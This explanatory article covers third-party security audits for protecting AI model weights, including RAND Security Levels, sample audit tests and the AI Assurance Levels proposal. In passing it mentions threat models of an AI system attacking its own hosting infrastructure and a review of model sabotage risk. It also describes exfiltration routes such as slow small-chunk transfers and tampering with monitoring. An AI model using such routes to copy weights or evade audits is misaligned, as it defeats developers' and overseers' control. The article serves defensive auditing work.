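# Third-party security audits for protecting AI model weights and other high-value AI assets

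## What is being protected, from whom, and what an outside security review is

In a third-party security audit, people from outside an organisation examine its defences. They compare what they find with a stated standard or claim, and reach a conclusion that a customer, an insurer or a regulator can rely on. Banks and power companies have had outside examiners for decades, but companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) are newer to them. An AI company's most valuable asset is a set of files that a thief can copy without removing the original.

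### Model weights and other assets

Those files hold the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted during training until the model gives useful answers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that these numbers represent what the model has learned. Customers of a closed-weight model, such as Anthropic's Claude, send requests to computers that the developer controls and never get access to the weights. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own hardware.

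*Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by Sella Nevo and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND (2024), focuses on the theft of weights largely because training a model costs far more than running it. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. RAND used an estimate that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Reproducing the weights from scratch requires the money, data, hardware and improvements in method that went into the training, while a thief who copies them needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves.

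Theft of this kind is hard to undo. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that when a developer publishes weights, hosting sites can later take the files down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies that others have already stored. The same would be true of stolen weights. The developer of a closed model can normally watch for misuse, ban accounts and send a fix to every user at once, but can do none of this for a copy on someone else's machines. Safeguards trained into the weights offer little help either. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which relatively few training examples removed such safeguards while the model kept its full capabilities.

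The commercial loss from theft is limited. The *International AI Safety Report* put the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, so a thief gains only a shrinking lead over what anyone can download for free. If the model has dangerous abilities, though, those months may matter most, because the developer and the authorities would still be working out how to contain the danger.

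Other assets besides weights are worth stealing. Gekker and colleagues list proprietary datasets, new architectures, training techniques and checkpoints. Checkpoints are copies of a model saved partway through training, and they can represent months of computing. Source code also belongs on the list, as do finished models that the company has not released, which may be more capable than any on sale.

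RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* focuses on weights partly because they are easier to guard than most other AI assets. A large model's weights take up terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to notice, and few people need to read the whole file. An architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorise, and many staff need to know it to do their work. Training data often come from public sources or commercial sellers, so the company never fully controlled them. An audit that certifies the protection of the weights may therefore show little about the security of the training methods, which a competitor might want just as much.

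Another asset to protect is the record of known weaknesses, which outside reviewers add to. A list of unrepaired faults is useful to the company and more useful to an intruder. After a break-in at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the company analysed the attack with an open-weight model on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this kept the attacker's data and the credentials it referenced inside the company. A firm that brings in an auditor similarly has to decide where to keep the auditor's notes.

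### Five classes of attacker, five Security Levels

How safe model weights are depends on who is trying to steal them. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and 6 information security specialists in government national security posts, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. The lowest class is amateurs with little money. The third includes hackers, disgruntled employees and terrorists, and the fifth is highly resourced state operations, which even the most advanced states mount infrequently. The second and fourth fall in between. Each class can do everything the classes below it can. Nevo and colleagues concede that the scale reduces money, expertise, staff and prior access to a single ranking.

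Each class of attacker has a corresponding Security Level, from SL1 to SL5, which is the protection needed to withstand it. According to RAND's announcement of the study (2024), a company at the lowest level relies on ordinary commercial security products, which will stop an amateur. At the highest level, it isolates the network that holds the weights. More money alone is not enough to get from the lowest level to the highest, because a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet at all hours, and a system that does so is difficult to isolate. The upper levels therefore constrain the business. Some of the measures that RAND proposed against the most capable states were not yet feasible in 2024.

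Against a target with only SL1 protection, the study estimates that an amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of success with a method of attack that would give the most capable state a chance above 80 percent. These figures are a rounded summary of expert opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers but much less about strong ones, so the estimates are least certain for the attackers that worry governments most.

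RAND published the levels as guidelines and said they should not be read as requirements or as part of a compliance regime. But an auditor needs controls, which are specific safeguards that someone can check are in place and working, such as a limit on who may read the weights. There is now a list of 262 controls for SL3.

### What the public record shows about theft

The *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but it did record other security breaches at leading AI companies, including a breach of Microsoft's email systems. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

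Since then, political attention has grown faster than the evidence. Around the beginning of October 2026, the Reuters reporter Alper wrote in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA* that few cases of stolen weights were known. She was reporting on letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their weights, and for an account of the defences in place. That he had to ask suggests the companies publish little of this information.

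As of 4 December 2026, the closest thing to a later case appears to be Fireworks AI, an American firm that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and attributed it to a financially motivated criminal group with the help of outside investigators. In the second, on 23 and 24 October, intruders reached the firm's development machines through a cloud provider that hosted them. Fireworks at first reported no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* quotes a later correction that adds "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" to the material accessed, for a limited set of accounts.

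Accounts of that correction differ over what was compromised. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's text, uses the phrase "incomplete models" and ties it to the first intrusion. The Chinese-language *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) describes unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers, and the Russian business outlet Инк also lists weights among the compromised data. If the Chinese and Russian accounts are right, criminals have reached model weights, but these were from unfinished models belonging to a hosting firm's customers, and the intruders seem mainly to have wanted to use AI services at the victims' expense. None of these reports names a leading developer's flagship model among the losses.

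No theft from a leading developer has been confirmed, but the public record would look much the same if a state had already succeeded. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most long-running intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice the theft.

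Discussions of weight security often include distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's and so copies its abilities without access to the weights. In September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of this practice and accused six Chinese AI firms of using it on a large scale against Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. An auditor could find every control in order on the servers that hold the weights and still miss a distillation campaign, because the copying happens through the service that the company sells. Gekker and colleagues name distillation among the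 risks that do not fit existing audit procedures.

### Four kinds of outside review

A security review is any structured outside examination of how well an organisation protects its assets, whether or not the examiners deliver a verdict. An audit is a review that tests the organisation against a standard and ends in a conclusion for others to use. A penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in to find weaknesses, can be part of either. Outside reviewers examine the operator, the private firm that owns or runs the asset, under four arrangements that differ in who holds the power. The table gives the typical form of each, but real schemes often mix them.

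| Kind of review | Who performs it | Who pays | Who reads the result | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary government review | Staff of a public agency | Usually the taxpayer | The operator and the agency, in confidence | Advice, which the operator may ignore |
| Commercial audit | A private firm that the operator hires | The operator | The operator, and anyone to whom it shows the report | A missing certificate, perhaps a lost customer |
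| Peer review among operators | Specialists from other operators, often through an industry body | The members, through fees and staff time | The operator and the industry body | Pressure from peers |
| Legally required audit | A regulator, or an auditor whom the law accepts | Usually the operator | The regulator, sometimes the public | Orders, fines or loss of a licence |

Governments hold classified intelligence on attackers that private reviewers cannot offer, and the *International AI Safety Report* points out that AI developers lack access to it. Gekker and colleagues argue that government teams who draw on this intelligence can test a company's defences better than commercial teams can. But operators can decline a voluntary review, so the success of such a scheme depends on its uptake, which is the share of operators offered a review, or of those most in need of one, that accept.

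Commercial auditors may not be independent, because the company being audited chooses and pays them. Gekker and colleagues propose separating auditing from consulting, rotating the assessors and giving government the authority to make spot checks. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments and audits to AI laboratories. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations with it in mind. Peer reviewers know the technology best, but they work for competitors because the industry has only a few companies. A legal requirement reaches operators who would refuse any other kind of review, but it also gives them a reason to focus on passing the audit, which can cost less than being secure.

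All four depend on examiners who know what to look for, and for AI companies that knowledge is still limited. Standards have multiplied, but Gekker and colleagues found that regulators and companies lack practical ways to check compliance. They want procedures that test what a company has installed, not just its paperwork. They also say research is still needed on whether two assessors would reach the same result and whether companies with good scores suffer fewer incidents. Until the second question is answered, a good audit result shows only that a company meets the standard, and readers have to assume that it is also harder to steal from. A separate proposal, the AI Assurance Levels, grades how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

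### A security audit is not a capability test

People use "AI audit" for two different exercises. In a security audit, examiners check access lists, networks, buildings and staff to find out whether an outsider or a disloyal employee could get at the weights. They can do this without using the model. A capability test measures what the model can do for someone who already has access to it, and testers can run it without seeing the server room. They might test whether the model can find flaws in software or help with a biological weapon.

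The use of "audit" for both model evaluations and security reviews causes confusion. The *International AI Safety Report* lists giving auditors full access before release among the possible precautions for open-weight models. Those auditors must be examining the model itself, since there is no point in guarding weights that the developer is about to publish. A reader could mistake this precaution for a review of the developer's security.

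AI companies' own safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, use capability tests to determine how strong a model's safeguards must be. A security audit can then establish whether those safeguards exist. A company may test its model carefully, find that it is dangerous, and still keep the weights behind defences that would stop only an amateur.

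Security auditing is in some respects the more mature of the two. Gekker and colleagues think ordinary penetration tests can be extended to AI infrastructure fairly easily, but they expect it to be hard to assess reliably whether a model's internal behaviour matches stated safety properties. They also call for threat models in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure that hosts it. The two kinds of work overlap here, because the model's skill at breaking into computers, which a capability tester measures, is part of the threat the security auditor has to assess.

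## RAND's Security Level 3 as a standard an auditor could test against

Until recently, the closest thing to an auditable standard for protecting model weights was RAND's 2024 study, which described a benchmark for each Security Level and left security teams to adapt it. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* set out 262 controls for SL3. They protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders, and address 31 methods of attack. RAND expects a company could put the controls in place step by step within six to 12 months.

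RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. The catalogue sorts controls into families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chain risk management. Several groups working on AI security have chosen to write an "overlay" on it, a document that states only what to add to or change in the existing controls. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) did this in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft for the highest level. They explain that high-security organisations already use the catalogue, that companies that follow it will have less to change, and that an overlay makes the new requirements easy to see.

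### From methods of attack to controls

The 2024 study shows how RAND decides which safeguards belong at each level. RAND first listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights, from password guessing to a military takeover of the building. It included a method if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully, or if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge. The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). RAND placed each safeguard in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the method it was meant to stop.

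Eight of the 38 methods were probably out of reach for the three weakest classes of attacker but feasible for states, so safeguards against them start at SL4. That leaves at most 30 for SL3. The 2026 report lists 31 "high-feasibility" methods, so RAND must have changed either the list or the threshold in between.

RAND could not set the whole benchmark from scores alone, because scores don't account for how safeguards interact or how much redundancy a system needs. It worked these questions out with its experts over several rounds. The resulting SL3 benchmark added about forty entries to those of the two lower levels and grouped them by what they protect or whom they concern: the weights, the model's resistance to hostile queries, the surrounding network, the staff and the testing of defences. SP 800-53 instead groups controls by type of safeguard, so the rules on who may read the weights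 belong to the same family as the rules on who may log in to the office network. An auditor using SP 800-53 to find out whether a thief could reach the weights has to trace the path across several families.

SL3 may also be the highest level on which experts agree closely enough to support an audit. In 2024 they largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and they differed over whether to make SL3 slightly stricter or looser, or to add or remove a few measures. They disagreed more fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

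### Three controls, from claim to finding

An auditor can only test a claim that evidence could contradict. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that based its promises on RAND's 2024 study and said its controls would make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". The paper gave the developer zero on one criterion because its thresholds for containing the model were not quantitative. An auditor would have the same problem with "extremely difficult", which is not quantitative either.

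The three examples below start from measures in RAND's 2024 benchmark for SL3. The company's claims, the evidence, the tests and the grounds for failure illustrate how an audit might go and do not reproduce RAND's wording.

Under the benchmark, authorised users reach the weights only through a software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions can require approval from several people. A company might claim that nobody can read the raw files, that 40 named employees can use the interface, and that no administrator can add a name alone. The auditor would watch the company export the list of permissions from the live system, and would ask for the approval records and a list of staff who have left or changed jobs. A spreadsheet the security team prepared for the audit is weaker evidence, since it shows only what the team believes. The auditor would compare the lists, then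 have an ordinary engineer try to open the files and an administrator try to grant access alone. The auditor would also search backups and test machines for undeclared copies of the weights, because RAND warns that a less secure copy leaves the weights open to theft even if the other defences are comprehensive. The control fails if anyone can read the raw files, a former employee's account still works, one administrator can grant access alone, or an undeclared copy turns up.

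It is harder to say whether 40 people is too many. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or unworkable. Unless the standard sets a limit, the auditor can only check that the company keeps to its own.

To test how a company monitors transfers, the auditor has to try to set off an alarm. A company at SL2 already tracks copies of the weights across its network, and SL3 adds automated detection of unusual activity and staff who review sensitive actions. Suppose the company claims that any unusual movement of weight data raises an alert and that someone responds within 30 minutes. The auditor would ask for the alert rules, several months of logs and records of how staff handled earlier alerts. The auditor would then place a decoy file the size of the weights on the protected servers and try to move it out, once in a single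 transfer and once slowly in small pieces. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to leave, and an alarm set for large transfers would never go off. The control fails if there is no alert, if nobody reads the alert, or if the logs have unexplained gaps. It also fails if someone who can move the weights can switch off the logging, even if that person has never done so. RAND's benchmarks don't add hardware limits on the output rate until SL4, so a company could pass this test at SL3 with software alone.

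For insiders, the benchmark includes an insider threat programme, security training, a channel for reporting concerns, and attack exercises in which testers play the part of an insider. *Issue Brief*, from the AI industry body Frontier Model Forum, recommends similar measures, including accurate records of staff permissions and tools that flag unusual behaviour. A company could meet these requirements on paper with a policy document and a yearly course. The auditor would therefore ask what cases the programme had opened in the past year, with names removed, and for the records of everyone who had recently left a team with access to the weights. One test traces each departure from the resignation to the closing of the account. In another, senior managers allow an employee with real access to try to take the decoy file, and the security team is not warned. The control fails if the programme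 misses the attempt or if accounts stay open after people leave. The auditor should not count a year with no cases as a pass, because it could mean either that the staff were loyal or that the programme missed what they did.

When a control fails, the auditor writes a finding that identifies the control, the evidence and what an attacker could do with the weakness. Failures of the same control can differ greatly in seriousness. A former employee's account that still works on a canteen booking system matters much less than one that can still reach the weights.

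The 2024 benchmark for SL3 also requires attack exercises by an elite external team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. An auditor could read that team's reports and check whether the company had fixed the faults it found. This would save the auditor some work and show whether the company acts on what reviewers find.

### Why a random sample of controls is a poor test

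Tests like these take time, and with 262 controls an auditor might prefer to check a sample. The following calculation is an invented example and does not come from RAND or from any real audit. Suppose that 5 of the 262 controls do not work and that the auditor tests 60 at random. Write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. There are C(262,60) possible samples, and C(257,60) of them contain only working controls. The chance of missing all five failures is

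C(257,60) / C(262,60) = (202 × 201 × 200 × 199 × 198) / (262 × 261 × 260 × 259 × 258) ≈ 0.27

or about 27 percent. To get the chance below 5 percent, the auditor would have to test 118 controls. If only one control has failed, a sample of 60 misses it 77 percent of the time, and the auditor would need to test 249 of the 262 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

These figures assume that a test always detects a failure when there is one. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of seven American security regimes, reports that some of the scanning tools used to check compliance with the payment card industry's standard did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, and that organisations with significant unresolved weaknesses sometimes received certificates. If each test in the example caught a real failure four times out of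 five, the chance of finding nothing would rise to about 36 percent.

Sampling is a poor fit for security, even though a larger sample would improve these odds. A financial auditor can sample invoices because the aim is to estimate the total error in the accounts, and a few small mistakes do little harm. In the example, 98 percent of the controls work, but an intruder who finds one of the five that do not could still get in. RAND similarly said in 2024 that extra spending on one kind of defence, such as blocking unauthorised code, does not make up for a gap in another, such as physical security.

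The 2024 benchmark requires two independent layers of security at SL3, so a single failed control should not be fatal. This protects the company, but it makes a random sample harder to interpret. If two controls guard the same path and both have failed, a sample of 60 includes both only about 5 percent of the time. About 35 percent of the time it includes just one, and the auditor might then report a minor weakness, assuming that the other layer is sound.

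A better plan is to start with the 31 methods of attack and, for each one, test every control that stands between the attacker and the weights. Random selection is still useful within a single control, where the items are alike. An auditor who cannot read 3,000 access approvals can read 100 chosen at random, and the company cannot tell in advance which ones to tidy up. The result should not be a percentage, because a company that passes 250 of the 262 controls may be nearly secure or easy to breach, depending on which 12 it failed.

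### What an SL3 verdict would leave open

A company with a perfect result in an SL3 audit may still be exposed to attacks that well-resourced states carry out routinely. RAND defines SL4 as the level for stopping most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, and the top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 of these operations a year.

The verdict would also leave out training techniques and design knowledge, which RAND covers in a separate five-level framework. The 2024 study on weights excluded attacks that alter a model or make it unavailable. Many of the same controls would help against these attacks, but an auditor who tested only for theft could not say how much.

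The leading companies may not have reached SL3. In December 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below that level. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied their practices, said they were "not even fully" there. The article does not identify who carried out the assessments or what they tested, so they cannot be given the weight of an audit. They are consistent with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which the company acknowledged that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the level required.

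### The state of work on SL4 and SL5

RAND's 2024 benchmark still appears to be the main public description of SL4. It calls for four independent layers of security and for confidential computing, which protects data from the rest of the machine while a processor is using it. The company can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. RAND also says the security team must have specific experience dealing with state attackers, and an auditor at this level would presumably need it too.

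Work on SL5 is further along, although that level is harder to reach. Thiergart and colleagues belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that includes security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre operators. It wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. It plans for an attack by an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The March 2026 draft covers ten families of controls and concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and specialised chips.

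Under the draft, the company would work on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in smaller enclaves inside it, each in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list multi-site training among their open questions, along with whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help.

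As it stands, the draft could also let a company approve its own SL5 facility without an outside examiner. Its rules for buildings are adapted from the US government's standards for facilities that hold secret intelligence, but they make the company's own chief security officer or site security manager the authority that accredits the building.

In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not currently possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that SL5 facilities for running already trained models can be built today with proven technologies. These facilities would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and accepts that these constraints rule out many other uses. The design does not cover training, so the weights would need protection elsewhere before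 they arrived.

Government standards are at an earlier stage. NIST is preparing overlays of SP 800-53 for AI systems, with model weights among the components they cover. In August 2026 it also released a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). An outline from NIST (2026) for the predictive AI overlay assumes that an organisation has adopted the moderate-impact baseline of SP 800-53, while Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from the high-impact baseline. Two companies could both claim to follow an AI overlay on SP 800-53 and have quite different defences, so an audit report would have to name the baseline as well as the overlay.

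### Can guidance serve as a checklist?

RAND offered its 2024 benchmarks as guidelines to inform a security team's decisions. On this view, an auditor who fails a company for lacking one of the listed measures is using the benchmarks in a way RAND advised against.

The 2026 report partly answers the objection. RAND now calls SL3 a "standardized framework", and a list of specific controls is much easier to audit than a general benchmark. But RAND is a research organisation and cannot oblige anyone to adopt its proposal. Mitch and colleagues found that a working compliance regime needs a body with authority and expertise, security requirements, a way to verify compliance and a way to enforce it. The 262 controls supply only the requirements, so someone else, such as a regulator, a large customer or an industry body, would have to supply the rest.

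A fixed list of detailed rules leaves a company less room to interpret them in its own favour. Mitch and colleagues add that common requirements can make firms more willing to spend on security if they trust that their competitors face the same rules. That matters in an industry where each company fears that precautions will slow it down.

The drawback of a list is that people start to focus on satisfying it. RAND warned in 2024 that an overly prescriptive framework may draw attention away from an organisation's specific needs. Lists also go out of date. Mitch and colleagues cite a review of the federal programme for securing chemical plants. The programme's cybersecurity guidance had not been updated for more than a decade, and some plants found that it no longer applied to them. Attacks on AI companies are likely to change faster than attacks on chemical plants. There is also no firm evidence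 that one style of rule protects better than another. Mitch and colleagues could not draw a conclusion because so little information about the security performance of regulated firms is public.

The objection is therefore best taken as advice on how to use the 262 controls. An audit could treat them as a minimum, state which version of the list it used, and add an attack exercise in which testers may use any method, including ones the list does not mention. It could also accept a different safeguard if the company can show that it works as well. RAND's 2024 study allows for this, because it distinguishes a company that falls short of a level from one that reaches the same goal in a slightly different way. But two auditors may then disagree about whether a substitute is as good, which is the problem a fixed list is supposed to solve.

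## The AI Assurance Levels proposal and what AI companies have had audited so far

Anyone who relies on an audit report needs to know how good the company's defences are and how sure the auditor is. RAND's Security Levels measure the defences. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate scale for the auditor's confidence, the AI Assurance Levels, which run from AAL-1 to AAL-4. A company can rate high on one scale and low on the other, for example when the auditor is almost certain that its defences are poor.

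The proposal came out alongside the launch of AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for independent audits of AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, founded it (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted. Its donors included the AI Underwriting Company and employees of leading AI companies. Two of the paper's authors work for the AI Underwriting Company, which has proposed an insurance standard that takes audits into account, and several others work for organisations that test AI models. These authors know the work well, but they or their employers could gain from a larger market for it.

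Brundage and his co-authors want audits to cover misuse of AI, unintended behaviour by AI systems, harm to users such as emotional dependence, and information security, including the theft of weights. Much of the scale therefore concerns how models behave, and an auditor would have to adapt it somewhat to judge how well a company protects its files.

### What each level allows an auditor to conclude

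| Level and duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance: a few weeks to a few months | One AI system, through the interface that customers use; a few internal documents; written statements; interviews with key staff | Nearly everything the company says about itself | No glaring problem turned up in the system examined |
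| AAL-2, moderate assurance: months | Some of the inner workings of key systems; samples of logs; incident records; full safety and security documents; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The company did what it said in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high assurance: several years | All models and training data; relevant internal messages; any system or decision the auditor chooses | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The claim is very likely true, and a major change would have come to light |
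| AAL-4, very high assurance: continuous | All of this, plus hardware and buildings, with inspections at short notice by several independent teams | That nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks and that well-studied encryption holds | The claim is true even if the company tried hard to cheat |

An audit at the two lower levels, AAL-1 and AAL-2, can catch mistakes and carelessness but will probably miss deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the two upper levels several million dollars a year. At $1 million, an AAL-2 audit would cost a little over 1 percent of the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

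Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, and concede that in some other fields work at this level would not qualify as an audit. One of the first examples was a review by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its own models. METR read an unredacted version of a relevant document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. The deepest access Brundage and colleagues knew of at the time included testing through the interface, some internal documents, one staff interview and private assurances from the company. These reviews dealt with what models do, and none of this access would let an auditor judge how well a company guards the weights.

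### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company claims that its weights are protected against organised crime. RAND's SL3 is meant to achieve roughly this, so an auditor could use the 262 controls as the standard. The evidence and conclusions below are invented to show how the scale might apply.

At AAL-1, the auditor's main tool is questioning the model through its interface, which reveals almost nothing about who can copy the weights. The auditor therefore has to rely on documents and interviews. The auditor might read the security policy, ask the head of security how staff get access to the weights, and obtain a written statement that only 40 people have it. These sources might contradict each other, for example if the policy requires two approvals but a manual lets one administrator act alone. If they don't, the auditor may conclude that three weeks of reading and interviews turned up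 nothing that contradicts the company's claim, but this doesn't establish that the weights are safe.

At AAL-2, the auditor can gather direct evidence over several months by exporting the access list from the live system, trying to move a decoy file out of the main weight store, and hiring penetration testers who use a criminal group's methods. The auditor might then conclude that the controls tested on the main store worked between March and June and that the testers did not get the weights out. If the testers fail, that is weaker evidence about the store's security than if they succeed, because real criminals may have more time or better luck.

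The conclusion also covers only the main store. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's safest system and misses a riskier one. A developer keeps many versions of its models, and may have sent some weights to a data centre that a customer controls. If researchers have left an undeclared copy on a test machine, a thief could steal the model even if everything in the AAL-2 report is correct.

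An auditor at AAL-3 has the authority to search for that copy anywhere in the company. Monitoring also continues for years, so a new copy should trigger a review. The auditor can therefore draw a much broader conclusion: "We know where the company keeps its weights, the controls on every route to them worked throughout the year, and we would have learned of any important change." That conclusion would still be wrong if someone had tampered with the monitoring itself.

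AAL-4 deals with that possibility. Several teams that share no tools or staff would check the same facts, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and visit without warning. The company's employees could earn a reward for reporting a theft that their employer had hidden. The auditor could then say that the weights are protected against organised crime even if the company has tried to mislead all the teams. The conclusion would still not cover theft by a state, because a higher assurance level makes the original claim more certain but does not broaden it.

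For this claim, the step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 probably matters most. A company has its own reasons to keep criminals away from its weights, so it seems more likely to be mistaken about where the copies are than to commit an elaborate fraud. AAL-4 would be worth its cost mainly to readers with reason to suspect the company of lying, such as a rival government checking compliance with an agreement.

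The unattributed assessments that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 cannot be put on this scale at all.

### Why the top two levels are not yet feasible

Auditors at the upper levels have to show that nobody has left out anything important, which they cannot do by checking only what the company shows them. Brundage and colleagues give the example of carrying model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, which takes little effort and leaves few traces. They suggest rewards for whistleblowers and "compute accounting", in which the auditor compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work the company has declared. A large gap might mean a secret training run. But compute accounting would do little to reveal theft of the weights, because copying a file uses almost no computing power.

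Deep access is also hard to reconcile with secrecy, because the information that would convince an outsider is often information that would help a thief or a competitor. Arms control inspectors have the same difficulty, and some treaties have needed purpose-built technology to get around it. For AI, one candidate is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method that would let a company prove a statement about its system without revealing anything else, but it is still too slow for practical use at scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have instead used OpenMined's PySyft software to run tests inside protected hardware so that each side could keep its secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

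The upper levels also require continuous monitoring, since someone can disable a safeguard in seconds. One method is to station auditors inside the company with about as much access as its own employees. Another is a data diode, a device that lets a small, agreed stream of information leave a server and lets nothing in. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that AAL-2 would be ready by early to mid-2026, but said it still needed agreed methods and rules for protecting the audited company's intellectual property. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

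### How auditors would handle the company's secrets

Before a merger, a company may let a "clean team" sent by the buyer read its confidential files. The team's members take no part in decisions for which the information could create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues would adapt this practice for AI audits. The most sensitive material would stay on the company's premises, where only part of the audit team could read it, under a strict confidentiality agreement. Elsewhere, auditors might use devices that the company issues and monitors, or read a summary written by an AI system instead of the original. Brundage and colleagues also want models to be tested in an environment where the auditors cannot take anything away and the company cannot watch the tests, because it could otherwise prepare for the next round.

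The AI Assurance Levels proposal also suggests dividing sensitive information among several auditors. One might see the network plan and another the list of people with access, so that a thief who got one auditor's notes would not have a complete route to the weights. But an audit of weight security depends on tracing such routes. The lead auditor, who takes responsibility for the whole audit under the proposal, would have to see enough of both to notice that a weakness in the network leads to an account nobody has closed. That auditor's notes would then be among the most dangerous audit documents if stolen.

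The board, senior executives and in some cases regulators would receive the full final report, while other employees and relevant government bodies could get a lightly redacted copy. The company could publish a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. The public should at least learn the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusion. For weight security, little more may be safe to publish, since a list of failed controls would help a thief until the company has fixed them.

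A company could use confidentiality to keep auditors away from its weakest systems. To discourage this, Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without justification, the auditor should infer that the withheld information is unfavorable, as financial auditors do. They also say an independent party should settle disputes quickly. At the upper levels, the proposal would also require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor.

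### Why findings should expire

An audit describes a company as it was during the audit. AI developers change their systems so often that, according to Brundage and colleagues, parts of a conclusion may be misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to include the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower grade when one of those conditions changes. A finding about weights might depend on where the company stores them, which software can read them and who runs the data centre. If the company rented space from a new cloud provider, the finding would no longer apply to every copy of the weights.

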